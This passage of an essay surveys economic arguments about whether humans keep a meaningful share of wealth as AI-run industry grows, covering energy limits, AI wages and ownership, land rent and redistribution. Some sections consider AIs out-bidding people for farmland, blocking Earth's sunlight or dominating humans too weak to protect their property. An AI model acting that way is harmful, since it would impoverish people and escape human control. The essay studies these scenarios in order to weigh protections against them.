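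Holding q constant is a simplifying assumption. If humans instead claimed unowned resources in proportion to their wealth, their share of total wealth would never change. If they got only 90% of their proportional part in every round, human wealth would grow by 0.9% whenever total wealth grew by 1%. Each doubling of total wealth would then multiply the human share by 0.93, and after 44 doublings humans would have about 5% of their original share. They would keep 74% of it if they got 99% of their proportional part, and one part in four million if they got half.

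### Where the doubling stops

The Sun's finite output limits the number of doublings. Its total output is about 31 doublings beyond the sunlight that reaches Earth and about 44 beyond present human energy use (see the first section).

The totals don't depend much on the collectors' efficiency. If they captured only a tenth of the sunlight, the economy would stop growing 3.3 doublings sooner. Expanding to other stars wouldn't restore the old pace for long either. The galaxy has around 100 billion stars, enough for another 36 or 37 doublings, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross it, and nobody can double their energy every year by travelling to stars that take thousands of years to reach.

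Forty-four doublings take about a thousand years at 3% a year, nearly 120 years at 30%, and less than four years if the doublings are monthly. If wealth grew in step with energy, a fixed holding would end with about one part in 20 trillion of its starting share in all three cases. Speed would matter a great deal for an owner who earned the going return and spent 4% of wealth each year, because faster growth would leave fewer years of spending. The ratio of that owner's wealth to a non-spender's would fall to 0.9% of its starting value if growth ran at 30% a year, 17% if the economy doubled every year, and 86% if it doubled every month.

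The weak point in these figures is the assumption that wealth is proportional to energy, though there is some evidence for it. In *Past production constrains current energy demands*, Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2020) compared each year's energy use with the world's total inflation-adjusted economic output over all of history up to that year. From 1980 to 2017 the world used about 5.9 gigawatts of power for every trillion dollars of accumulated output, and the ratio fell only from 6.0 in the 1980s to 5.8 in the 2010s. They argue that if a steady fraction of output goes into lasting capital, energy use should be proportional to the capital stock as well.

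This is weak evidence for extrapolating over 44 doublings, because both quantities rose smoothly over those 38 years, and almost any two smoothly rising quantities can look proportional for a while.

 The running total also counts every meal anyone has ever eaten, so it is not a measure of what people now own.

Over the past 75 years, yearly economic output doubled 3.8 times while energy demand doubled 2.6 times, according to the Energy Institute's figures. If that pattern continued, 44 doublings of energy would bring about 65 doublings of output. Natural scientists and economists have long disagreed over how far better technology can loosen physical limits on growth, as *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) recounts.

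The error could also be in the other direction if energy became very cheap. Suppose wealth grew by only half a doubling each time energy doubled. Wealth would then double 22 times while energy doubled 44 times, and a fixed holding would end with one part in four million of its starting share. It would keep at least 1% of that share only if total wealth doubled fewer than seven times over the same period. A holding would do better if its own price rose as the economy grew, as the price of scarce land might, but it would then no longer be fixed.

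## The case that human owners keep pace

A fixed holding becomes a smaller share of total wealth because its owner has no stake in the things that are growing. The owner can correct this by buying a stake in them. When a company with human shareholders sends its machines to an unclaimed asteroid, the metal becomes human wealth as soon as the company owns it, and the human share doesn't fall at all. In the last section, q stood for the fraction of new wealth that goes to humans. If firms do all the claiming, q is the fraction of those firms' gains that belongs to human shareholders.

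### Retirees in a machine economy

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy run by "ems", computer models of particular human brains. An em could do whatever the person it was modeled on could do, and factories could make hardware for more ems as fast as they make other machines. The world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, but Hanson thinks an em economy could plausibly double every month.

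All humans would have to retire at once, because ems would work for less than a person needs to live on. But humans would start out owning all the capital, and it would double every month along with the economy. In a year, their wealth would grow about 4,000-fold. Hanson expects ems to leave the retirees alone, much as workers today don't rob pensioners, because both groups rely on the same institutions. The em era might last only a year or two, and Hanson doesn't claim to know what would follow.

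The competition that puts humans out of work would also keep ems poor. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, Hanson told Klein (2016) that wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running an em, because employers could always get another copy of a good worker. Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* quotes a similar forecast from Hanson, in which the few future humans who aren't robots may live well while most of humanity's descendants live near subsistence. Workers who earn that little have nothing to invest, so the capital stays with its human owners. Ems might still need some savings, because after perhaps a century of subjective experience an em would have to retire to a slower speed, and somebody would have to pay for the computer that ran it.

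Hanson claims only that humans would get rich *collectively*. Many people own little besides their ability to work. Without insurance or some arrangement for sharing, they would run out of money and starve. Some past societies made such arrangements and others didn't, and Hanson expects the same mixture again. The change could take as little as five years, so Hanson advises people to secure assets or insurance long before it starts.

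In the AXRP interview, Guive Assadi suggests giving machines more than subsistence by letting AIs with lasting goals refuse tasks, demand wages, and buy shares, land and bonds. Humans could be "pure rentiers", living entirely on income from what they own. They could own the companies that develop AIs, the suppliers of computing power and data, land, and firms that make other things, but not the AIs themselves. Assadi compares this to the abolition of slavery, after which people could still own everything except other people.

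The exception is large, because AIs would do nearly all the work. It also raises the question of why a company would train an AI that could keep what it earned. Assadi answers that developers would have to train AIs that wanted to pay them back, which would give developers a commercial reason to get an AI's values right. As a compromise, the law could give the developer part of the equity in each AI. Assadi doesn't expect repayment to last if it relies on willingness alone, because the values of AIs will drift as new kinds replace old ones. Humans would then depend on their rents and dividends, and their share of wealth would depend on how much AIs had left over to invest.

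### Why nearly all income would go to owners

Both scenarios assume that owning things pays far better than working. Trammell and Patel explain why in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start with the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was probably wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulated tools, each extra tool earned less, and workers earned more because labor had become scarce relative to tools. In rich countries, capital's share of income has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

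Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. If they keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so far that their combined income shrinks. The evidence that capital behaved this way is fairly strong. One review they cite, which covered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, found that machines do not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

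A robot that can do any job brings its own hands. Robots would therefore stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100%. This need not mean that wages fall. In a separate essay on wages and full automation, Trammell gives an example in which output is

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

Here K is capital, L is labour, and A and B measure how productive technology makes each of them. Machines can produce without any workers, but they also make workers more productive. The share of income that goes to wages is

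√(BL) / (√(AK) + √(BL))

When AK equals BL, workers get half of all income. When AK is 100 times BL, they get 9%, and when it is 10,000 times BL, they get 1%. If only K has grown, the wage has by then risen about 50-fold, so workers are much richer even though they get a far smaller share of income.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects that capital's share could rise to 70% or 80% and stop there, rather than reach 100%. He calls the disappearance of labour's share a knife-edge outcome, which would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital to grow without limit. People add to capital only while the return covers its yearly loss of value and rewards them for waiting. Rapid progress makes machines better at replacing workers, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value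 every year and savers want 3%, a machine must earn 33% of its price each year, however many machines there already are. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below 33%.

That seems too strong. In Trammell's example the return never falls below A, so capital grows without limit at any value of A above 33%, which is a wide range. If machines could double their own number every year, their return would be 100%, about three times what is needed. Obsolescence also makes the next machine cheaper. A chip loses value because a buyer can soon get the same computing for 70 instead of 100, and at 33% a year a chip that costs 70 has to earn only 23. But this argument works only if the price of the chip's output doesn't fall.

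In a later interview with Patel and the economist Alex Imas, Trammell offers a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months. If people quickly had enough of everything machines could make, they might spend most of their money on things they want from a human being, such as ballet, and labour's share could even rise. Trammell thinks this less likely, because machines also bring new things to buy. A Mongolian of the distant past might have predicted that people would end up spending all their money on singers if he expected automation to bring only more horses, yogurt and yurts.

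Albrecht is right that capital's share could rise for decades without coming near 100%. That would be good for the human share of wealth. If workers still received a fifth of all income, people who owned no shares could buy some out of their wages. (Albrecht also argues that taxes on capital would lower wages during this period, which matters for the policies in a later section.)

### Rich humanity, poor humans

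Once nearly all income comes from capital, incomes are as unequal as the ownership of capital. If everyone held their wealth in the same index fund covering every company, the Gini coefficient of American incomes would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the current figure for wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest a figure closer to 0.95, because the capital that stands to gain most is in firms, and few people own much of it. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

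Trammell and Patel give the following breakdown of publicly traded shares owned by American households in 2023. The last column follows from their figures.

| Households, by wealth | Part of all publicly traded shares | Average holding, where 1 is the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% | 54 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | 0.02 |

The average household in the top group therefore has 2,700 times as much in shares as the average household in the bottom half. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. Ownership of young private firms is even more concentrated, and these firms may gain more from AI than listed ones.

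Suppose a family has $200,000 in its house and $10,000 in an index fund. Total wealth and the fund then both grow a thousandfold, while the house keeps its value. The family now has $10.2 million and is 49 times as rich, but its share of all wealth has dropped to 5% of what it was. A neighbour who owned only a house has a thousandth of their former share. A family with the whole $210,000 in the fund would now have $210 million and the same share as before.

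Inequality would then stay the same if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses, because all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel doubt that saving and returns would be equal. The rich have tended to save more and earn higher returns, and a small difference in either compounds, as the last section showed.

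In the past, several things slowed the concentration of wealth, and automation would weaken them. New fortunes often go to the founders and early employees of fast-growing firms, which stops the heirs of old fortunes from collecting all the gains. If machines that somebody owns do the founders' work, the machines' owners collect the gains instead. Poor countries have on average grown faster than the richest ones for about 75 years, because they had plenty of labour and could import the equipment to use it better. If labour no longer mattered, each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Young people could also no longer build wealth by saving from their wages, so a child's prospects would depend on how much the parents had and how much of it they passed on.

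In Trammell and Patel's model, people own every machine, so the human share of wealth stays at 100%. Most people's share could still become as negligible as if AIs had made the gains, although a human government could tax the people who gained.

### If AIs own what they earn

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel simply assume this 100%. They expect charitable trusts to own a growing part of the world's capital, but they do not treat AIs as possible owners. The best returns would presumably go to AIs whose job was to find them. Mowshowitz thinks that if the law let AIs keep what they made, they would end up with all the capital, even if everyone respected human property. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay makes the same forecast, citing Millidge's argument that AIs will understand the new industries better than human investors.

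Trammell and Patel's description of who will "inherit the earth" supports the objection. In their account, the winners start out rich, save almost everything, take risks roughly according to the Kelly rule, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. AIs would start with nothing, but they might well beat humans on the other three. Trammell and Patel mention that AIs may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy.

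In the interview, Patel suggests that competition would favour AIs, or firms run by AIs, that care about growth and have little interest in human services. Trammell agrees that those who never tire of accumulating wealth will have most of it in the long run. Trammell thinks that heirs and foundations have so far spent down such fortunes, but that an AI that never died would have no heirs.

AIs would still need some starting capital, and wages are the obvious source. In Trammell and Patel's model, a robot is capital, so its earnings go to whoever owns it. If the robot legally owned itself, those earnings would be its wage, and it could invest them.

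Suppose humans own all wealth at first, everyone reinvests everything, and all investments earn the same return. AIs receive a fraction k of all income as wages, after paying for the chips and electricity they run on. The other 1 − k goes to the owners of capital in proportion to what they own, so human wealth grows by 1 − k per cent whenever total wealth grows by 1%. The human share is then

(W₀ / W)ᵏ

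where W₀ is total wealth at the start and W is total wealth later. The table gives the human share after ten doublings of total wealth, and after the 44 doublings that separate present energy use from the Sun's whole output.

| Part of all income that AIs save from wages (k) | After 10 doublings | After 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 74% |
| 3% | 81% | 40% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 0.01% |
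| 60% | 1.6% | about 1 part in 90 million |

Human workers receive roughly 60% of income today. If AIs took over that whole part and saved it, human owners' share of wealth would become negligible even if they made no bad investments. But AIs, unlike human workers, would have to rent the hardware they think with. In Hanson's economy, where anyone can hire another copy of a worker, the owners of the computers collect nearly the whole wage, so k is close to zero.

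An AI could keep more if nobody could copy it without its consent. Assadi says in the AXRP interview that training a model currently costs about as much as running it over its lifetime, so a developer breaks even only if the model earns about twice its running costs. As a rough illustration, suppose AIs earn 60% of all income, spend half of that on running costs and repay nobody. Then k is 30%. If developers own nine-tenths of the equity in their AIs, k drops to 3%, and after ten doublings the human share is 81% instead of 12.5%. The terms on which AIs repay their makers could therefore matter more than whether they earn wages. A developer who expected no repayment would have little reason to train the AI.

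An AI might also spend its wages. Assadi gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. It could work, invest and buy paperclips with the proceeds, but it could not reinvest the money it spent on them. If it spent a larger share of its income than human owners did, it might never catch up with them.

AIs could also found firms. Trammell and Patel note that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand very quickly, largely by taking customers from established ones. They expect founding a firm to stop creating new fortunes once the founders are AIs owned as property. If AI founders own themselves, they would keep making new fortunes this way, and each one would lower the human share of wealth.

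Suppose human-owned firms are worth 1,000 in total. An AI with a better design sells 80% of its new firm to human investors for a small sum, keeps 20%, and wins the whole market. The new firm is then worth 1,000 and the old ones nothing. Humans now own 800 and the AI owns 200, though nobody has stolen anything. Property law protects a shareholder's title to shares but not their price. If this happened ten times, with AIs and humans buying into each new firm in proportion to their wealth, humans would be left with 11%.

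The founder's 20% share is negotiable. At the start, humans would own every chip, launch site and power station, and an AI with no savings would need some of them, so the owners could demand nearly all the equity in return. But they would be competing with one another for the best founders, and an AI with a good enough plan could use their rival offers to keep a larger share. The owners' bargaining position would also weaken over time, since an AI that had already succeeded once could pay for its next firm itself.

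### Who holds the shares, and who can buy them

Whether human owners keep pace depends mostly on who owns the equity in the firms that claim new resources and whether ordinary savers can buy it. If humans own all of that equity, the human share of wealth cannot fall, however fast the firms grow. If ordinary savers can also buy it, people with modest savings can keep pace with rich investors.

Trammell and Patel are fairly pessimistic about access. As mentioned in the last section, private firms hold a growing share of American corporate capital, and AI may strengthen one cause of this trend. When a firm's value lies in secret technology, outsiders can't easily judge it, and publishing the details may destroy some of its value. Such a firm can get a better price from a few large investors who can afford to investigate it. Rising inequality would reduce access further, because firms go public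 to reach more investors, and they would have little reason to do so if a few people held nearly all the money.

In the later interview, Trammell sounds more hopeful. Excluding tiny firms, private companies account for well under 20% of the market value of American companies. Trammell expects OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon, and thinks AI may make the disclosures required of public companies cheaper.

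Patel is more worried. Before index funds, it was very hard to own a slice of the whole economy, and most of today's value comes from a small part of the economy of a century ago. Someone who didn't own that part would have fallen far behind. Patel doubts that Nigeria, for instance, owns much of Anthropic or the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, and thinks owning the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 index would not be enough.

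Whether a broad fund is enough may depend on who profits from AI. Imas contrasts electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the people and firms that used it, with social media, whose profits went mostly to the platforms. If AI is like electricity, any successful company will have gained from it, and a fund that holds all companies will keep pace. If a few firms keep the profits, savers need shares in those firms. Imas thinks any government that wants to give everyone a stake faces the same difficulty, because it would have to decide which companies to include.

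Savers also need to own shares before the firm makes its gains. In the first section's example, a firm spent 100 to bring home an asteroid worth 1,000. People who owned the firm before the expedition share a gain of 900. If the firm sells shares to the public only afterwards, savers pay a price based on its full value of 1,000, so a hundredth of it costs 10. Their holdings then grow as fast as the firm does, but the 900 has already gone to the earlier owners.

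## The case that a tiny share is enough

A saver who buys shares only after a firm has made its gains will never own much of the new wealth. But people need food, heating, medicine and company, and none of these gets worse because a firm near Mercury has grown a millionfold. On this view, only absolute wealth matters, and a falling human share does no harm in itself.

In *Open Thread 415* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calculates that if the economy grows 100-fold, someone with $25,000 in the stock market now will have $2.5 million. People with no savings would need help, but this would take only a small share of total wealth. After 100-fold growth, 1% of all wealth would equal everything people own today, and after millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough to match it. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Alexander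 still recommends having some savings, because people in the first industries that AI transforms might have a very bad time before the growth arrives.

### What the energy could buy

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman estimates in five steps how much skilled machine work Earth's energy could support for each living person. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any work a person can.)

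1. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere.
2. Industry harvests 5% to 10% of that, which is close to the most the planet could sustain. Among 8 billion people, this comes to at least a million watts each.
3. A human brain runs on 20 watts. If computers become as efficient as brains, a million watts can run 50,000 brains' worth of AI.
4. An AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year. Millions of Americans earn over $100 an hour, and at that rate a year of non-stop work costs $876,000, or roughly $1 million.
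5. Fifty thousand such workers would cost about $50 billion a year, for each person alive.

Without the rounding, a million watts would supply $44 billion of work. The 1.25 million watts that each person gets from 5% of the sunlight would supply $55 billion.

The third step is the most speculative. Such efficiency is physically possible, since brains achieve it, but engineers may not reach it. Nvidia's H100, a chip that Shulman considers close to a brain in raw computing speed, draws up to 700 watts. At that rate, a million watts would run only about 1,400 brains' worth of AI, though the work done would still cost over $1 billion a year at today's wages.

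The dollar figure is what people would charge today for the same hours, and nobody would receive it as income. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for all 50,000 AIs would cost about $876,000 a year, and competition would push the price of their work down towards the cost of power and chips. Fifty thousand doctors couldn't make one patient 50,000 times healthier, and Shulman accepts that some tasks have steeply diminishing returns. An economy a trillion times larger might predict local storms only a week or so further ahead.

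Shulman estimates that about 2 billion times as much energy is available beyond Earth as on it. If industry used even half of that energy, each person's share could power 50 trillion brains' worth of AI.

People wouldn't need wages to benefit. Some governments already spend half of their country's output, and if they kept doing so in an economy hundreds of times larger, their citizens could be hundreds of times richer. High taxes today discourage work and investment, but once industry has grown until only natural resources limit it, a government could auction those resources and hand out the proceeds without discouraging either very much. In Shulman's example, people who could earn $500,000 a year in wages might get $100 million a year from resource revenue, and voters in a democracy would readily choose the revenue.

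### A billionth of the solar system

Humans could own a tiny share of the economy and still be rich. If an economy used the Sun's entire output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and humans owned a billionth of it and AIs the rest, the human share would be 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts, about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that share would give each person 48 million watts, compared with about 2,400 today.

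Everyone would then have 20,000 times as much energy as the average person uses now. By Shulman's method, that energy could run 2.4 million brains' worth of AI for each person, and that work would cost $2.1 trillion a year at today's wages. Because of the heat they give off, most of the machines would have to run in space and send back designs, discoveries and finished goods.

An unequal division would still leave many people rich. If holdings were as unequal as American share ownership, the average household in the poorer half would have 2% of the mean, or about a million watts a person, which is 400 times today's average use. But many of those households own no shares and would get only what others gave them.

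A billionth is also far more than humans would have if they only kept today's wealth, which would end up near one part in 20 trillion of the total. Finishing with a billionth would mean humans had become 20,000 times richer, through shareholdings, taxes on AI-owned industry or gifts.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources. In the first, humans get everything. In the second, everything goes to AIs that gain far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. In the third, those AIs get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. Someone who wants the most total well-being would find the third division about 99.99% as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might find the third at least 90% as good as the first.

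Whether the human estimate is right depends on how quickly people's wants fade as they get richer. The possible gain is the improvement from today's standard of living to owning the Sun's whole output. The table shows how much of that gain people would get from a small share of the output, if wealth grows in step with energy.

| Value of an extra dollar | Part of the possible gain from a 0.01% share | Part from a one-billionth share |
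|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.01% | 0.0000001% |
| Halves when spending doubles | 70% | 32% |
| Falls to a quarter when spending doubles | over 99.9999% | 99.995% |

Economists often assume that people are something like the bottom row. If so, almost nobody should mind losing the other 99.9999999%. Shulman and Bostrom's 90% lies between the lower two rows. For anyone in the top row, a tiny share is a disaster, however rich it makes them.

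### Whether AI wealth counts as a loss

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, argues that a peaceful fall in the human share could be acceptable or even good if AIs have minds that matter morally. People let children grow up, gain legal freedoms and become powerful, and Barnett sees no reason to refuse the same to an equally sophisticated mind just because it runs on a computer. Barnett also expects advanced AIs to have rich and varied aims, rather than a single trivial one such as making paperclips.

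Barnett limits the claim to peaceful change, in which AIs neither rob people nor make the planet unlivable. In Barnett's reading of the Industrial Revolution, many landed aristocrats lived as well as ever or better while their class lost importance, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Barnett also favours giving AIs freedoms gradually, since people know much less about how AIs will behave than about how children will.

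Christiano warned against this kind of tolerance in 2014. The wish to let other minds pursue their own ends is a human preference, and machines might not share it, just as bacteria and corporations don't. People who gave up the future out of fairness might therefore give it to owners who don't care about fairness. The warning applies even if AIs respect property, because property law would not make them share anything that humans don't own. Barnett's case is only as strong as the forecast of what AIs will value, and developers' choices in training will partly determine those values.

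Equal concern for AIs could also use up the money for redistribution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could multiply very quickly, and governments would soon run out of funds if each had the same claim to a basic income as a person. An equal stipend would fall towards the cost of running a digital mind. A digital mind as efficient as a human brain would need 20 watts, while a human body needs 100 watts in food alone. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that limits on copying might be fair, since societies would also limit births if people could have a baby every few minutes.

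### Prices that richer bidders set

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) objects that if the economy grew astronomically while food stayed scarce, a minute relative income might buy only a minute amount of food, however large that income was in absolute terms. Its example is the part that biofuels played in recent famines, when demand for fuel competed with demand for food and people who had lost no property could no longer afford to eat.

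Korinek expects the things machines buy to become cheaper faster than the things humans buy. A holding might then keep its value relative to average prices while its owner can afford less and less food.

A simple formula shows when this happens. Suppose a resource has supply R and a fraction f of all spending goes on it. Someone with a share s of all spending can buy at most

s × R / f

of the resource. If the person's income is fixed, s halves each time total spending doubles, so the outcome depends on what happens to R and f.

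| Resource | Supply (R) | Fraction of all spending (f) | What a fixed income can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, with new collectors keeping pace | doubles | unchanged | unchanged |
| Farmland that machines want as much as people do | unchanged | unchanged | halves |
| Farmland that machines have no use for | unchanged | halves | unchanged |

The middle row is the dangerous one. If a woman has a fixed income of 100 and her food grows on land that rents for 2, the rent is 64 after five doublings and 128 after six. She then can't afford to eat, even if machines have reduced every other cost of farming to zero. If humans did a billionth of all spending, and everyone, including AIs, spent the same fraction of income on Earth's land, all 8 billion people could rent about 15 hectares between them.

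Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, describes how a large enough population of AIs could bid up the price of farmland, which can hold computer hardware as well as crops, until a human wage no longer covered food. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. But Barnett expects that even then people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

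The danger comes from resources that nobody can make more of. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) contrasts an economy where machines can reproduce every input, so nothing fixed holds back growth, with the centuries before industrialization, when limited land kept most people close to subsistence. Barnett thinks that rapid invention could keep wages above subsistence for many years, but that land and energy will become the limits again once technology approaches what physics allows. UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes the gloomiest version, in which superintelligent machines gain control of more and more of the scarce resources and push most people below subsistence.

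Food prices have a ceiling, though. Machines that would use a field only for its sunlight will pay no more for it than the same energy costs them in orbit. People can also grow food under lamps. Even if only 1% of the electricity ended up as food, 10,000 watts would feed one person. Someone with 48 million watts would have thousands of times that much, whatever land cost. But 10,000 watts is about four times what the average person uses now, so people whose incomes stayed fixed could still go hungry unless energy became cheaper.

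The kind of help people receive also matters. Korinek's proposals include a subsistence income and property rights that only humans could hold. A cash income fixed today could buy less as rents rose, but a field reserved for humans would feed the same number of people no matter how much machines could pay for it. The proceeds of Shulman's resource auctions would also protect people, because those proceeds would rise with prices.

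### Harm that takes nobody's property

A farmer's deed covers the field but not the sunlight on its way there. If collectors in space blocked a tenth of Earth's sunlight, the planet would cool by about 7 degrees Celsius, not counting any extra cooling from spreading ice. Industry on the high seas could also warm the planet until the field dried out. In both cases the farmer would still own the whole field. The assumption that AIs respect property therefore still allows them to ruin what people own. Barnett's idea of a peaceful transition rules this out, since it excludes heating the atmosphere until people die.

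A Dyson swarm that left Earth its sunlight would lose only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. While the swarm was doubling every year, it would make up for that loss in about a fiftieth of a second. Once the swarm was complete, the loss would be permanent but would stay the same size.

Being able to spare something easily isn't in itself a reason to give it away. Someone with $200 billion could give a stranger $90 without noticing, which is roughly the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, but most strangers never get it. People do spend small parts of their budgets on saving endangered species, and AIs might feel the same way about humans. A legal right to Earth's sunlight would be much safer than hoping for this. If AIs respect property, they would presumably respect that right too.

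Limits on heat would cost the machines more, because industry starts out on Earth and moving it to space takes time. Shulman compares the problem to climate change and suggests that states could receive quotas for emitting heat, perhaps in proportion to their populations. The quotas might also become a source of income. If each person held a permit for the million watts in Shulman's estimate and rented it to industry for one cent per kilowatt-hour, it would bring in about $88,000 a year. The price couldn't rise far above the cost of moving the industry to space, but even a low price would provide a good income for most of the world's people.

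### More energy, more years

People may never stop wanting more of some things, however much they own. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its epilogue accepts permanent inequality in claims to space as long as everyone is rich by present standards. The July 2026 critique *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that this inequality would affect how long people live. It argues that a second mansion adds little to a life, but thinking uses up energy, so the lifespan of a mind that runs on a computer can be roughly proportional to the energy it owns. The owner of one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand galaxies.

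The critique concedes that the owner of one galaxy would still live for an extremely long time. So would someone with a small part of one star. Over the Sun's remaining 5 billion years or so, the 48 million watts in the earlier example could give a mind running on 20 watts about 12 quadrillion years of experience. For a person who values the last of those years as much as the first, a billionth of the resources is only a billionth as good, which puts that person in the top row of the table of wants. Few people can confidently say how they would value their quadrillionth year.

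The argument is much weaker for people who keep their bodies. A body uses about 100 watts however rich its owner is, and how long it lasts depends mainly on medicine. Once a treatment exists, giving it to a billion more people can be cheap. But a rich society doesn't automatically look after its poorest members. According to the critique, people in rich countries still die because medicine is rationed or they have no home.

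People also want rank, which absolute wealth can't give them. Alexander admits that it might grate to have a neighbour who will always be richer, even if the neighbour's moon is only 20% bigger. He answers that people can compete for many kinds of status, including kinds that money doesn't measure, such as Dolly Parton's and Malala Yousafzai's. This may comfort people who envy their human neighbours, but AIs might come to outdo humans at singing and campaigning too.

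### Keeping a small share safe

Humans with a negligible share of wealth may be too weak to protect it. Rich AIs could dominate them in the way that Forethought fears one country could dominate the others. Shulman expects democracies to share the wealth, but fears for people under dictators who no longer need them as soldiers, workers or taxpayers. Shulman and Bostrom think lasting protection is the harder part of any bargain, and suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses putting law enforcement on every spacecraft sent to settle space, so that ownership wouldn't depend on the owner's strength. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic because market democracies have survived many earlier predictions of crisis, although democracies then needed their citizens' work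 and would no longer need it.

### Signs to look for

We should be able to tell fairly early from prices whether machines compete with people for necessities. The most useful comparison is between a modest household's total income, including dividends and benefits, and what it pays for food, housing, heating and water. If AI-run industry grows tenfold and these things become easier to afford, that will be good evidence for Shulman's side. If farmland, water or electricity becomes harder to afford, wealth in space won't help such households until it can supply those things or pay for them. The cost of growing food under lamps is especially important to track because it limits how much damage a rise in land prices could do.

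For sunlight and climate, the evidence will come from laws. States could adopt enforceable rights to both before anyone builds collectors or industry large enough to do harm. A right to Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy available to the builders of a swarm of solar collectors by less than a billionth. If they fought even that, people would have good reason to doubt that they would give up more.

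## Whether land and other scarce things keep their value

A rise in land rents could leave people on fixed incomes hungry, but it would make landowners rich. If humans owned all the land on Earth and machines needed it, rent might sustain the human share of wealth even if AIs owned every machine. Things that nobody can reproduce might rise in price as everything else becomes plentiful, so holdings of them need not lose relative value.

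### Rent and bottlenecks

Economists define *rent* as income from owning something that nobody can reproduce, such as land. David Ricardo explained in 1817 how it arises. The worst field in use earns no rent, because its tenant could do just as well on the next empty one. If another field yields ten more sacks of grain for the same work, its owner can charge about ten sacks for it. When the population grows and farmers start farming worse soil, the good field's advantage over the worst one grows, and its owner collects more rent without doing anything.

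Owners of other bottlenecks can profit in the same way, but usually not for long. In the June 2026 interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, Patel observes that Nvidia's H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, although much better chips have come out since. High prices encourage manufacturers to make more chips, but people can add only a little land, by reclaiming it from the sea.

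Whether rent keeps growing depends on whether the scarce thing is essential or replaceable. On an imaginary island with 100 fields, a robot with a field grows 10 tonnes of food a year and a robot without one grows nothing. If there are 50 robots, half the fields are empty and landlords can charge almost no rent. If there are 200, the robots' owners bid against each other until the landlords get nearly all of the 1,000 tonnes. If there are 10,000, the landlords still get nearly all of the 1,000 tonnes, and most of the robots have no field to work.

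Now suppose a robot without a field can grow 6 tonnes under lamps. Nobody will pay more than 4 tonnes to use a field, since a field adds only that much to the harvest. With 200 robots, the landlords collect 400 tonnes out of 1,600, or a quarter. With 10,000 robots, they still collect 400 tonnes and eat as well as before, but the island now produces 60,400 tonnes, so their share falls to 0.7%.

Most cases fall somewhere between these two. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. Below 1, the scarce input is essential in the sense used here, and above 1 it is replaceable. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, use a standard formula of this kind to ask how much limited resources would hold back a larger population. It implies that if the amount of land is fixed and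 all other inputs multiply by G, then

rent / other income = starting ratio × G^(1/σ − 1)

The table shows what happens if rent starts at 5% of income and all other inputs multiply by 100.

| Elasticity (σ) | Total income grows | Rent grows | Rent as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (essential) | 17-fold | 282-fold | 84% |
| 1 (borderline) | 79-fold | 79-fold | 5% |
| 2 (replaceable) | 91-fold | 10-fold | 0.5% |

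Landowners get richer in every row, but they gain on everyone else only in the top row. In that row, the shortage of land also limits what machines can produce, so 100 times the inputs yield only 17 times the income. Growth is therefore slower when land is essential, at least until people find more of it.

Land can earn a steady share of income and still lose its share of wealth, because its price also depends on the interest rate. If buyers don't expect the rent to rise, a field that earns 5 a year is worth 100 when the interest rate is 5%, but only about 17 when it is 30%. Land also lacks the price floor that machines have, since a machine's price can't stay far below the cost of building another one.

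### Three centuries of British farmland

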